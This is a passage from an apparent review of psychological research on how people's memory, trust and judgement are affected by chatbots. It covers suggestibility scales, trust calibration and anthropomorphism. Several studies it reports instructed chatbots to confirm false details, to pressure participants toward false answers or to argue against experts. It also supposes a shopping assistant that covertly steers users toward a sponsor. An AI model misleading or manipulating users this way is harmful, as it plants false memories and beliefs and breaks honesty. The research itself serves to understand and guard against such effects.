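This produces several scores. Yield 1 is the number of leading questions the person gives in to in the first round (0 to 15), and Yield 2 is the number in the second. Shift is the number of answers that change between rounds, with the neutral questions included (0 to 20). Total suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift, so it runs from 0 to 35. Suppose Maria answers as follows:

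| Maria's answers | Questions | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion both times | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Accepts it only the first time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts it only the second time | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Resists it both times | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes her answer to a neutral question | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Keeps her answer to a neutral question | 4 | – | – | 0 |
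| Score | 20 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Maria's total is 5 + 5 = 10. The average in a general-population sample of 157 people was 7.5 (4.6 for Yield 1 and 2.9 for Shift), with a standard deviation of 4.6, so she is about half a standard deviation above average. Shift counts changes in either direction, so one of her ten points comes from dropping a false detail she had accepted in the first round.

The total combines two fairly separate tendencies. In an early sample of 195 people, Yield 1 and Shift correlated at only 0.24 among men and 0.15 among women. Someone who accepts ten leading questions and never changes an answer scores 10, as does someone who resists every leading question but changes ten answers under pressure. A chatbot that presupposes a cracked heat exchanger would be a danger to the first person, while the second would be more at risk from one that keeps telling them they are wrong.

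The standard scores also don't separate acceptance from compliance, since Maria may have said yes just to please the examiner. Some researchers ask people to recall the story again a week later, to see whether the suggested details have become part of their memory. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* calls this delayed suggestibility.

Scores are lower when there is no examiner in the room. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, gave the test to 560 students as a web survey. Their average Yield 1 was 1.4, while averages for German students who took it face to face were between 3.9 and 5.5. Online participants could read the story for as long as they liked and chose from a list of answers that included "I do not know". The alpha for Yield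 1 was only 0.43, compared with 0.77 in Gudjonsson's own research. The web version would be more convenient for a chatbot experiment, but most people would score close to zero on Yield 1, and the differences between them would be largely noise.

### Why people accept leading questions

Gudjonsson and Noel Clark proposed in 1986 that people are most suggestible when they are unsure of the answer, trust the interviewer's intentions and believe they should be able to answer.

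When asked whether John grabbed the boy's arm or shoulder, a listener who clearly remembers that he grabbed neither can say so. One who isn't sure but trusts the examiner will probably assume that John grabbed one or the other, since an honest person would hardly ask otherwise. If they also feel that they should know the answer, saying "I don't know" amounts to admitting failure, so they pick the arm. A listener who is just as unsure and just as trusting, but who regards "I don't know" as a perfectly good answer, can say that instead of guessing.

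The same account covers the second round. People who are confident in how they have been answering may respond to criticism by searching their memory harder, while less confident people may take it as evidence that their answers were wrong and look to the questions for better ones.

This theory concerns formal questioning, so it should apply quite well to a chatbot that takes a witness statement or processes an insurance claim. In most conversations with chatbots, though, the user asks the questions. Users may be very uncertain and quite trusting, but they feel no obligation to know the answer already. When a chatbot includes a false detail in its reply, the situation is closer to the misinformation experiments, in which people receive a misleading detail from an outside source after the event.

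### False memories from chatbots

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on this kind of suggestibility with a language model. The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants played Pac-Man for a few minutes and were then randomly assigned to four conditions, with 50 people in each.

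The control group was not questioned. A second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted "AI police chatbot", which moved on after each answer. The fourth group answered them from a GPT-4 chatbot, which also commented on the answers.

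The researchers instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were right, repeated that the robbers had come by car and praised their attention to detail. If someone disagreed, it could tell them that their answer did not match the evidence or what most people had said. One participant wasn't sure whether any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

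Everyone then rated 25 statements about the video from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. All but six participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Condition | False memories at once | After a week | Excess over control at once | Excess after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
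| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. On average, someone in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.8 of the five false details.

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the GPT-4 group had as many false memories after a week as on the first day. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled over that week, so the chatbot's effect relative to the control group fell from about 26 points to 16. The control group may have picked up some false details from questions in the first memory test, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo.

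The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so a chat window alone doesn't seem to have much effect. GPT-4 produced significantly more than the scripted chatbot, and it added feedback that combined a repeated suggestion, an official-sounding confirmation, praise, criticism of wrong answers and sometimes an appeal to the majority. Any of these could have caused the increase, and some involve compliance or conformity more than suggestion. The experiment also had no human interviewer using the same lines, so it can't show that people are more suggestible with an AI than with a police officer.

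Average confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the control group (1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). A false memory scored at least 1, so the control group's average must include zeros from people who had none. Both averages therefore reflect how many people had false memories as well as how sure they were of them.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), several of them from the same group of researchers, then studied a chatbot that discusses an article instead of questioning a witness. They gave 180 people an article to read and assigned each person to one of five conditions: no intervention, an honest or misleading summary, or an honest or misleading chatbot to discuss the article with. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones.

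According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a report for the news site PsyPost, the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development, and shoplifting in Britain, and the model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 36 people in each condition answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, and five of those questions concerned the misinformation.

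People who had talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. They were also the least confident in their memories overall, whereas in the robbery experiment confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. Perhaps a chatbot that contradicts what people have just read makes them doubt all of it. It is less clear whether the misleading summary increased false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in their abstract that it did, but Hedrih describes the increase as small enough to be chance. With 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

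No independent team appears to have replicated either experiment. Both used OpenAI models that are now outdated, and in both the researchers told the model to mislead. The results therefore show that a chatbot can distort memory when told to, but not how often an ordinary chatbot's mistakes end up in users' memories. The participants also had no personal stake in the robbery or the articles. People might be harder to mislead about their own lives, or easier if the chatbot remembers something they told it months ago but gets it slightly wrong. The article experiment tested memory only immediately afterwards.

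AI-generated errors can affect memory outside a conversation too. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident. Having people look actively for errors, or watch footage from an officer's camera, largely prevented this. Nobody seems to have tested similar safeguards in a chat, where there is often no footage to check and the next message arrives within seconds.

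A well-designed chatbot can also protect memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses who first told their story to the chatbot invented fewer details in a later interview than a control group, and about as few as witnesses who had first spoken to a person. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* compared questions from ChatGPT with questions from people in interviews with 78 children aged six to eight. ChatGPT drew out less false information overall because it asked fewer questions, but the amount per question was about the same. These results make it unlikely that talking to a machine in itself distorts memory. The machine's questions and its responses to the answers seem to matter much more.

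### Whether a suggestibility score predicts any of this

No published experiment has shown that a standard suggestibility score predicts who will form false memories in a conversation with a chatbot. Chan and colleagues did not give their participants the Gudjonsson scale or any other suggestibility test.

They did look at 16 other characteristics and attitudes. People had more false memories if they were more interested in crime investigations, more familiar with AI technology or less familiar with chatbots. Age, gender, education, need for cognition and how trustworthy people found the AI made no significant difference. Oddly, the two kinds of familiarity with AI had opposite associations with false memories. This can happen by accident when a statistical model includes two characteristics that tend to go together, so the finding needs repeating before anyone builds on it. The analysis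 also did not test whether any characteristic mattered more with one kind of interviewer than with another, so it cannot show whose memory the chatbot changed most.

The Gudjonsson scale has also predicted the misinformation effect poorly in research without chatbots. Battista and colleagues showed 184 students a video in which a professor accidentally touches a student while helping them. The next day, half of them read a report insinuating that the professor had behaved inappropriately with students. They made more errors when they described the video, but their scores on the scale did not predict how many.

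This was a weak test, though. The report cast suspicion on the professor but planted few details that a witness could wrongly remember. It raised the error score by only about one point out of 100, so there was very little for any trait to predict. Battista and colleagues also used the total score, which would make a link with Yield alone harder to detect. People with higher suggestibility scores had remembered fewer correct details on the first day, before anyone misled them (a correlation of −0.22). That result does fit Gudjonsson and Clark's theory, because people who remember less have more to be uncertain about.

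To run a fair test with chatbots, researchers would measure people's Yield and Shift face to face some weeks beforehand, then randomly assign them to an honest or a misleading chatbot. If the scale measures something general, the misleading chatbot should have a larger effect, relative to the honest one, on people with higher Yield scores when it includes false details in its questions, and on people with higher Shift scores when it tells them that their correct answers are wrong.

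## Trust, reliance and the failure to match them to accuracy

The man with the old boiler didn't know what a new one should cost or how often a fifteen-year-old one breaks down. He could not check most of what the chatbot told him, so he had to decide how far to trust it. Trust is an attitude of expecting the system to be accurate or well-meaning when one cannot check. It affects the susceptibilities described so far, because people accept arguments and leading questions more readily from a source they trust. Trust can also sway people without any argument. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people gave up an answer they were sure of because a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" named a different one.

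### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and accepts this vulnerability even if they cannot monitor the other party. This willingness depends on whether the truster judges the other party to be competent (ability), to wish the truster well (benevolence) and to stick to acceptable principles (integrity). It also depends on the truster's own propensity to trust, since some people trust strangers more than others do.

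Ability applies easily to a chatbot, but benevolence and integrity are harder to apply because it isn't clear that a chatbot has motives or principles. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use three rough equivalents for machines: how well the machine performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. The boiler man could reasonably ask whether the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on boilers, whatever he thinks about the chatbot's intentions.

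Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that someone could lose something. This attitude differs from willingness to rely on that person or machine, which also depends on the stakes. Someone may expect a chatbot to be right about medicines 95% of the time and still refuse to take a dose it recommends.

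Reliance means acting on what the system says. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully, which is true of language models for almost everyone who uses them. But reliance also depends on circumstances such as time pressure. An operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, and a student with an essay due in an hour may copy from a chatbot they distrust.

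*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they trusted chatbots and whether they checked the answers. A survey of this size could miss a weak link, but it gives little support to the idea that people who trust chatbots are the ones who don't check. This is a problem for much of the research, which measures trust only by asking people about it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas et al., 2026) reviewed 33 recent studies and found that 24 measured trust only this way. Twelve of the 33 did not define trust, and the other 21 took their definitions from nine different sources.

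### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 likewise trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. Workers in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

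The sailors and pilots trusted their systems too much, and the mill workers trusted theirs too little. The weakness is therefore poor calibration, a mismatch between how much a person relies on a system and how often it is right, and not trust itself.

Someone can be well calibrated on average and still misjudge a chatbot's accuracy on particular subjects. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about cooking and 60% of the time about tax. A user who expects about 80% accuracy on everything will check too many recipes and too few tax rules. Lee and See call this low specificity. They use "resolution" for how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. A user who expects 80% accuracy on cooking and 75% on tax has noticed the difference but greatly underestimates it. Chatbots make both problems likely, because they answer questions about tax in the same window and the same confident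 prose as questions about cooking.

There is some evidence that trusting people are better at matching their trust to accuracy. In the research that Lee and See review, people with a strong general tendency to trust were no more gullible than others, and they predicted more accurately who would prove trustworthy. In one experiment, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, while low scorers caught 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust more readily to what a machine can do. These studies are decades old and none involved a chatbot, but they are a good reason not to treat a high trust score as a sign of susceptibility.

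### The weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them an advisor's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the advisor, as a share of the distance between the two estimates:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the boiler man guesses that a call-out costs £100. The chatbot estimates £140, and he settles on £130. He has moved £30 of a possible £40, so the weight he gave the advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it completely.

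Whether 0.75 is sensible depends on who is more accurate. If neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate on average is

best weight = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the man's own errors and *a* is that of the advisor's. If his is £20 and the chatbot's is £10, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, and he is close to it. If the chatbot's is £40, the best weight is 400/(400 + 1,600) = 0.2, and he relies on it far too much.

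*CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to trust and rely on computer-generated information too much, which means giving it more weight than is best. People show algorithm aversion when they give an algorithm's advice too little weight. Dietvorst and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it was still more accurate than the human alternative.

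Algorithm appreciation, a term Logg and colleagues introduced in 2019, means giving advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Either weight may be higher or lower than the best one. Someone who gives a person's advice a weight of 0.5 and a machine's 0.75 shows algorithm appreciation, but if the best weight for the machine's advice is 0.8, they are relying on it too little, so this is not automation bias. People can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion, because they may favour the machine at first and then turn against it when they see it fail.

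The formula works only with numerical answers, and it is undefined when the advisor agrees with the person, because the denominator is then zero. For questions with only two possible answers, researchers usually count how often people switch to the advisor's answer.

### Advisors that were always, sometimes or never right

Jones and colleagues used this kind of question in four experiments to test whether people learn how far to rely on a language model. Participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

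To give the advisor a track record, the researchers had it argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers. Some participants received feedback that gave the correct answer after each conversation, while others never learned it.

The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The first two involved 123 and 128 students and ended with a question the students had been unsure about. The third involved 420 students and ended with a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the advisor had to talk them out of the right answer. Some of these students saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another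 participant.

| Final question | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
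| Experiment 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI, participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human, participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are the shares of participants who switched to the advisor's answer. With feedback, people relied much more on an AI that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record made no difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be chance, so a model that had given four wrong answers was probably about as persuasive as one that had given four right answers.

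People who are unsure often change their minds even without outside influence. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is a participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance falls from 50% for someone with no confidence to 0% for someone who is certain. The estimate averaged 40% in the first experiment, so the never-right advisor's 61% overstates its influence. In the third experiment, the estimate was only about 3%, so almost all of the 48% there was due to the conversation.

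In the final conversation of the third experiment, the advisor was wrong whatever its record, so the 67% figure means that two thirds of the people who had learned to rely on a good advisor gave up a correct answer. Their reliance was reasonable given what they had seen, but it left them exposed to the advisor's first error. People can use a track record to estimate how often an advisor will be wrong, but they have to examine each answer to find out whether it is one of the errors.

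Participants also did not always act on what they noticed about an advisor's accuracy. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the never-right advisor in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. In the second, participants without feedback realised that the always-right advisor had made fewer errors than the others, but followed all three about equally often.

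In their first conversations in that experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 88% if its answer was true and 54% if it was false. Many people therefore rejected a false answer and then kept relying on the advisor that had given it. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

Even people who knew that the advisor was unreliable couldn't tell why. Participants in the first experiment thought it about equally likely that the advisor that was never right was making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Outside the laboratory, a user who thinks a shopping assistant's bad advice is an honest mistake may keep asking it for recommendations when it is in fact steering them towards a sponsor's products.

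Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of first disagreements, before it had any record, and 90% of final ones, after a perfect record. The increase was not statistically significant, but the comparison is slightly unfair because GPT-5 argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared only conversations in which GPT-5 was randomly assigned to argue for or against the truth, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%, which was just significant. A good record probably adds some trust, though there is little room for trust to rise.

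Earlier research had suggested that people can judge an advisor without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's 2000 study, participants guessed the dates of historical events, and a very bad guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, could reveal a poor advisor. People can't spot a poor advisor this way when a question has only two options. Jones and colleagues also chose early questions that participants had answered confidently, but made sure that half of those answers were wrong, so participants couldn't use their own confidence to tell who was right when the advisor disagreed.

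An electrician who asks a chatbot about wiring is better able to judge its answers, and might quickly learn how far to rely on it. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know. The researchers also did not pay participants for correct answers, and they told the advisors to argue for false ones. Ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these deliberate errors.

### Human advisors

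In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of all conversations and with human advisors in 65%. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisors. One reason may be that the human advisors often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed, for example, that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Participants who learn that an advisor was right despite a bad explanation may attribute this to luck.

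The AI's messages were about four times as long, and 94% of the participants who talked to it recognised it as an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's reasoning from the effects of message length or of knowing the advisor was an AI.

Being right clearly helped human advisors, who won 65% of final disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. The effect was less clear for GPT-5, which won 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference just short of statistical significance. The human and AI gaps did not differ significantly, so it would be premature to conclude that being right matters less when the advisor is an AI.

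Human advisors did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected, winning only 26% of those disagreements. Knowing that the answer was wrong, or feeling uncomfortable defending it, seems to have weakened their case.

### Vigilance and the Trojan horse

In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues coined the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against false information from others. As people take in a claim, they also look for reasons to doubt it. They consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, has been right before, or hesitates, and whether the claim fits what they already know.

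Mercier argues that people are hard to influence because they reject claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from sources they have no reason to trust, so most propaganda and advertising has little effect. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, cites recent research suggesting that people discount advice according to the advisor's motives much as an ideal statistical reasoner would.

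Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that these defences work well against people but argues that conversational AI may get past them without deceiving anyone. The argument has four premises:

1. People provisionally accept what they hear unless something makes them doubt it.
2. In people, fluency, helpfulness and a lack of self-interest are good signs of knowledge and goodwill, partly because they take effort.
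3. Language models have these qualities whether or not they are right.
4. People respond to the qualities in a chatbot as they would in a person.

If all four are true, people will tend to accept what a chatbot tells them with less scrutiny than it deserves. Maynard calls the qualities "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really has them, but they don't carry the information they would in a person.

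Suppose, for example, that 90% of people who understand a subject can write fluently about it, compared with 30% of people who don't. Because fluency is three times as likely from someone who understands, a reader who starts at even odds should become 75% confident that a fluent writer knows the subject. But suppose a chatbot writes fluently 99% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong. Its fluency should leave the reader 50% confident that the answer is right, but a reader who responds to it as they would to a person will become 75% confident.

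The claim that people accept things by default is most plausible when they have no firm opinion, which is often why they are asking a chatbot. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, most people who were sure of their answer ignored a bare hint that contradicted it. The conflict with their own view gave them a reason to doubt the hint, as both Mercier and Maynard would expect. Unsure people in the second experiment switched about 90% of the time, though they had heard arguments rather than just a bare claim.

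Decent evidence supports the idea that fluency and goodwill are informative signs in people. The human advisors failed to defend answers they disbelieved, which suggests that ignorance or insincerity shows even in short text messages. Swindlers are also fluent and helpful, but the premise only requires these signs to be better than nothing.

The way a language model argues gives people little indication of whether it is right, at least when it sets out to persuade. The AI persuaded people who began at 50% confidence of a false answer almost as easily as of a true one. But the models used mathematics and general principles more when they were right, and more often acknowledged the other person's point before disagreeing when they were wrong. Readers could learn to notice such differences, and developers can add signals such as expressions of uncertainty. In one experiment with an AI search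 engine, answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person reduced both trust and agreement. This would help people match their trust to the model's accuracy only if the model expressed uncertainty mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people respond to a chatbot's fluency and helpfulness as they would to a person's. GPT-5's success rate in first disagreements (83%, against 50% for human advisors) is consistent with this claim, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 gave better arguments. A good test would keep the arguments the same and change only how fluently the chatbot expresses them. Maynard proposes research of this kind, in which some AI answers include hedging and hesitation.

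The experiments also suggest a different failure from the one Maynard describes. If people's defences had been down, they should have accepted true and false answers equally readily from the start. In the second experiment, however, people resisted the false answers but failed to lower their trust in the source. Maynard does predict that clear feedback about errors would restore some scepticism, and it did in the first and third experiments.

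Maynard goes further and argues that even a perfectly accurate chatbot could be a risk, because its users might stop evaluating what they read. Relying on a source that is always right is perfectly calibrated, so the harm would have to come later, through a failure of specificity, when those users carried the habit over to a less accurate system or an unfamiliar subject. Maynard presents the whole argument as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

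### Warmth and personalisation

If people treat a chatbot's friendliness as a sign of goodwill, they should trust a friendlier chatbot more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gave this part of the argument a reasonable test with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts were exaggerating, and decided again.

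The researchers made four versions of the assistant, all using the same arguments. Two were warm, meaning they greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. One of the warm versions and one of the others explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might have read about flood sensors in terms of monitoring patients.

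The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies made the assistant less persuasive by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like salesmanship, or that the analogies diluted the arguments.

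This counts against warmth as a simple cause of trust, but it doesn't rule it out. Participants gave even the neutral assistants an average warmth rating of 4.5 out of 7, so extra friendliness may have added little. The personalisation was also superficial because it changed only the wording. In earlier research on shopping, trust rose when a system recommended products that matched what people wanted.

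Decisions hardly differed between the four versions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, while fewer than 10% moved the other way. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as deference to an AI over experts, but the assistant spoke last and the experts never replied. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have switched anyway.

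Two kinds of trust had opposite associations with persuasion. People who thought the assistant was competent lost more confidence in the experts, while people who felt emotionally comfortable with it lost less. Only belief in its competence was associated with switching. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI thought the assistant was less competent but followed it more, so they also relied on it without much trust. Participants answered the trust questions after making their decisions, so some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just agreed with it.

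### A scale of trust in language models

The Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) is also based on the distinction between emotional trust and trust in competence. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) drew on research into trust between coworkers to develop the index. They asked 1,000 Americans to rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then used the answers of the 521 who had tried a language model to choose the final six.

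Three statements measure what the researchers call closeness: feeling dismay when language models are unavailable, sharing worries about one's wellbeing with them, and spending time improving one's prompts. The other three measure what they call reliance: depending on language models at work, trusting them more than other people, and trusting their results while making the final decision oneself. The two parts have alphas of 0.89 and 0.78, so answers within each part are fairly consistent. People who had used language models averaged 14.6 out of 30, compared with 7.4 for people who had never used them.

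The scale probably does not measure two separate things. In De Duro and colleagues' final analysis, closeness and reliance correlated at 0.94, so a person's position on one almost determines their position on the other. They had earlier cited a correlation below 0.85 as a reason to keep the two separate. They defend the distinction because reliance correlated slightly with cognitive flexibility (0.07) and closeness did not, but this is weak evidence.

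Agreeing with the statement about keeping the last word raises a person's trust score, even though the statement describes someone who makes up their own mind. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to its opening words, which are about trusting the results. *Talk2AI* (2026), which used the index in a study of repeated persuasive conversations, also scored agreement with "the final word is always mine" as high trust.

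De Duro and colleagues dropped two statements from their scale, including the one that dealt most directly with accuracy, which was about whether language models work competently and without making things up. They removed it because it was statistically related to both parts of the scale about equally. The final "reliance" score is also self-reported, so it is closer to a measure of attitude than of behaviour. Someone who uses a chatbot constantly and checks everything important could get the same score as someone who never checks.

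To measure calibration, researchers would have to give each person both right and wrong advice and compare how often they followed each. In the first conversations of Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the group followed right advice 88% of the time and wrong advice 54% of the time, a difference of 34 points. Scoring an individual would take far more than five conversations. Someone given two pieces of right advice and two of wrong advice could only score −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100, so one lucky guess would change their score by 50 points.

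## Treating the system as a person and becoming attached to it

The man makes up his mind about the boiler, types "thanks, that's really helpful" and closes the window. Another user has talked to one companion chatbot every evening for a year. When the company withdraws the model behind it, she cries, sleeps badly for a week and tells her brother she has lost a friend.

Both of them treated a chatbot somewhat like a person, but that description covers four different things. People may respond to a chatbot socially out of habit, as the man did. They may also believe it has a mind, feel close to it, or depend on it, meaning that they find it hard to cope without it. The woman's grief is good evidence that she felt close to the chatbot but weak evidence that she thought it had feelings, since people also grieve for fictional characters and childhood homes. If she kept working and seeing her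 friends, she may not have depended on it much.

### Politeness without belief

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's own sentences back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum was disturbed that such a simple program could affect sensible people so quickly.

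Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass later studied such reactions in experiments, which led to the theory that "computers are social actors". In one experiment by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. Participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the theory's main claim is that people mindlessly apply their social habits to machines that give enough social cues.

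According to a recent revision, frequent chatbot users may develop different habits with chatbots than with people, so a regular user's "thanks" may just be a way to end a task. Even if it means more than that, it is weak evidence of how readily a chatbot could influence that user.

### Believing that there is someone there

It is hard to find out whether people think a chatbot has a mind. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*). Afterwards, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. But when asked to say in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of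 view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

Perhaps many of those who rated the system as conscious just meant that it was responsive, or had not considered the question before being asked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked British adults separately whether AI assistants *seem* conscious and whether they really are. Most thought the assistants are not really conscious.

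People can know that a chatbot is software and still have the impression of a mind. In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) argue that this happens because fluent language implies a speaker who understands and remembers. In their example, a model got a calculation wrong and, when the user asked why, said it had been lazy and overconfident. They argue that disclaimers often fail because the rest of the conversation keeps suggesting that someone is there. Their argument is philosophical and has no data of its own, but it fits the case of Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program.

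### Three reasons to see a mind

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed the leading theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. They argued that three factors determine how much people attribute human characteristics to things:

- **Available knowledge about people.** Everyone knows what it is like to be human, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they try to understand something unfamiliar. The more the thing looks or behaves like a person, the more readily they apply it.
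- **The need to predict.** Treating something as if it had intentions is a way to make sense of it. People whose computers often malfunction are more inclined to say that the computer has a mind of its own.
- **The need for company.** People who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere. In a later study by Epley and colleagues, lonelier people saw more human qualities in gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

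A chatbot engages all three because it writes like a person, its answers are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour.

In 2010, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published a questionnaire to measure how much individuals differ in this tendency. Respondents answer 15 questions about animals, nature and technology on a scale from 0 to 10, including to what extent the average computer has a mind of its own and to what extent the wind has intentions. High scorers showed more moral concern for nonhuman things, trusted them more and were more open to social influence from them.

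The questionnaire predates modern chatbots, though, and may predict less about how people respond to them. Seeing intentions in the wind takes more imagination than feeling that a chatbot has understood a joke. If a chatbot's humanlike writing leads nearly everyone to see human qualities in it, a person's general tendency to see minds in things adds less to the prediction.

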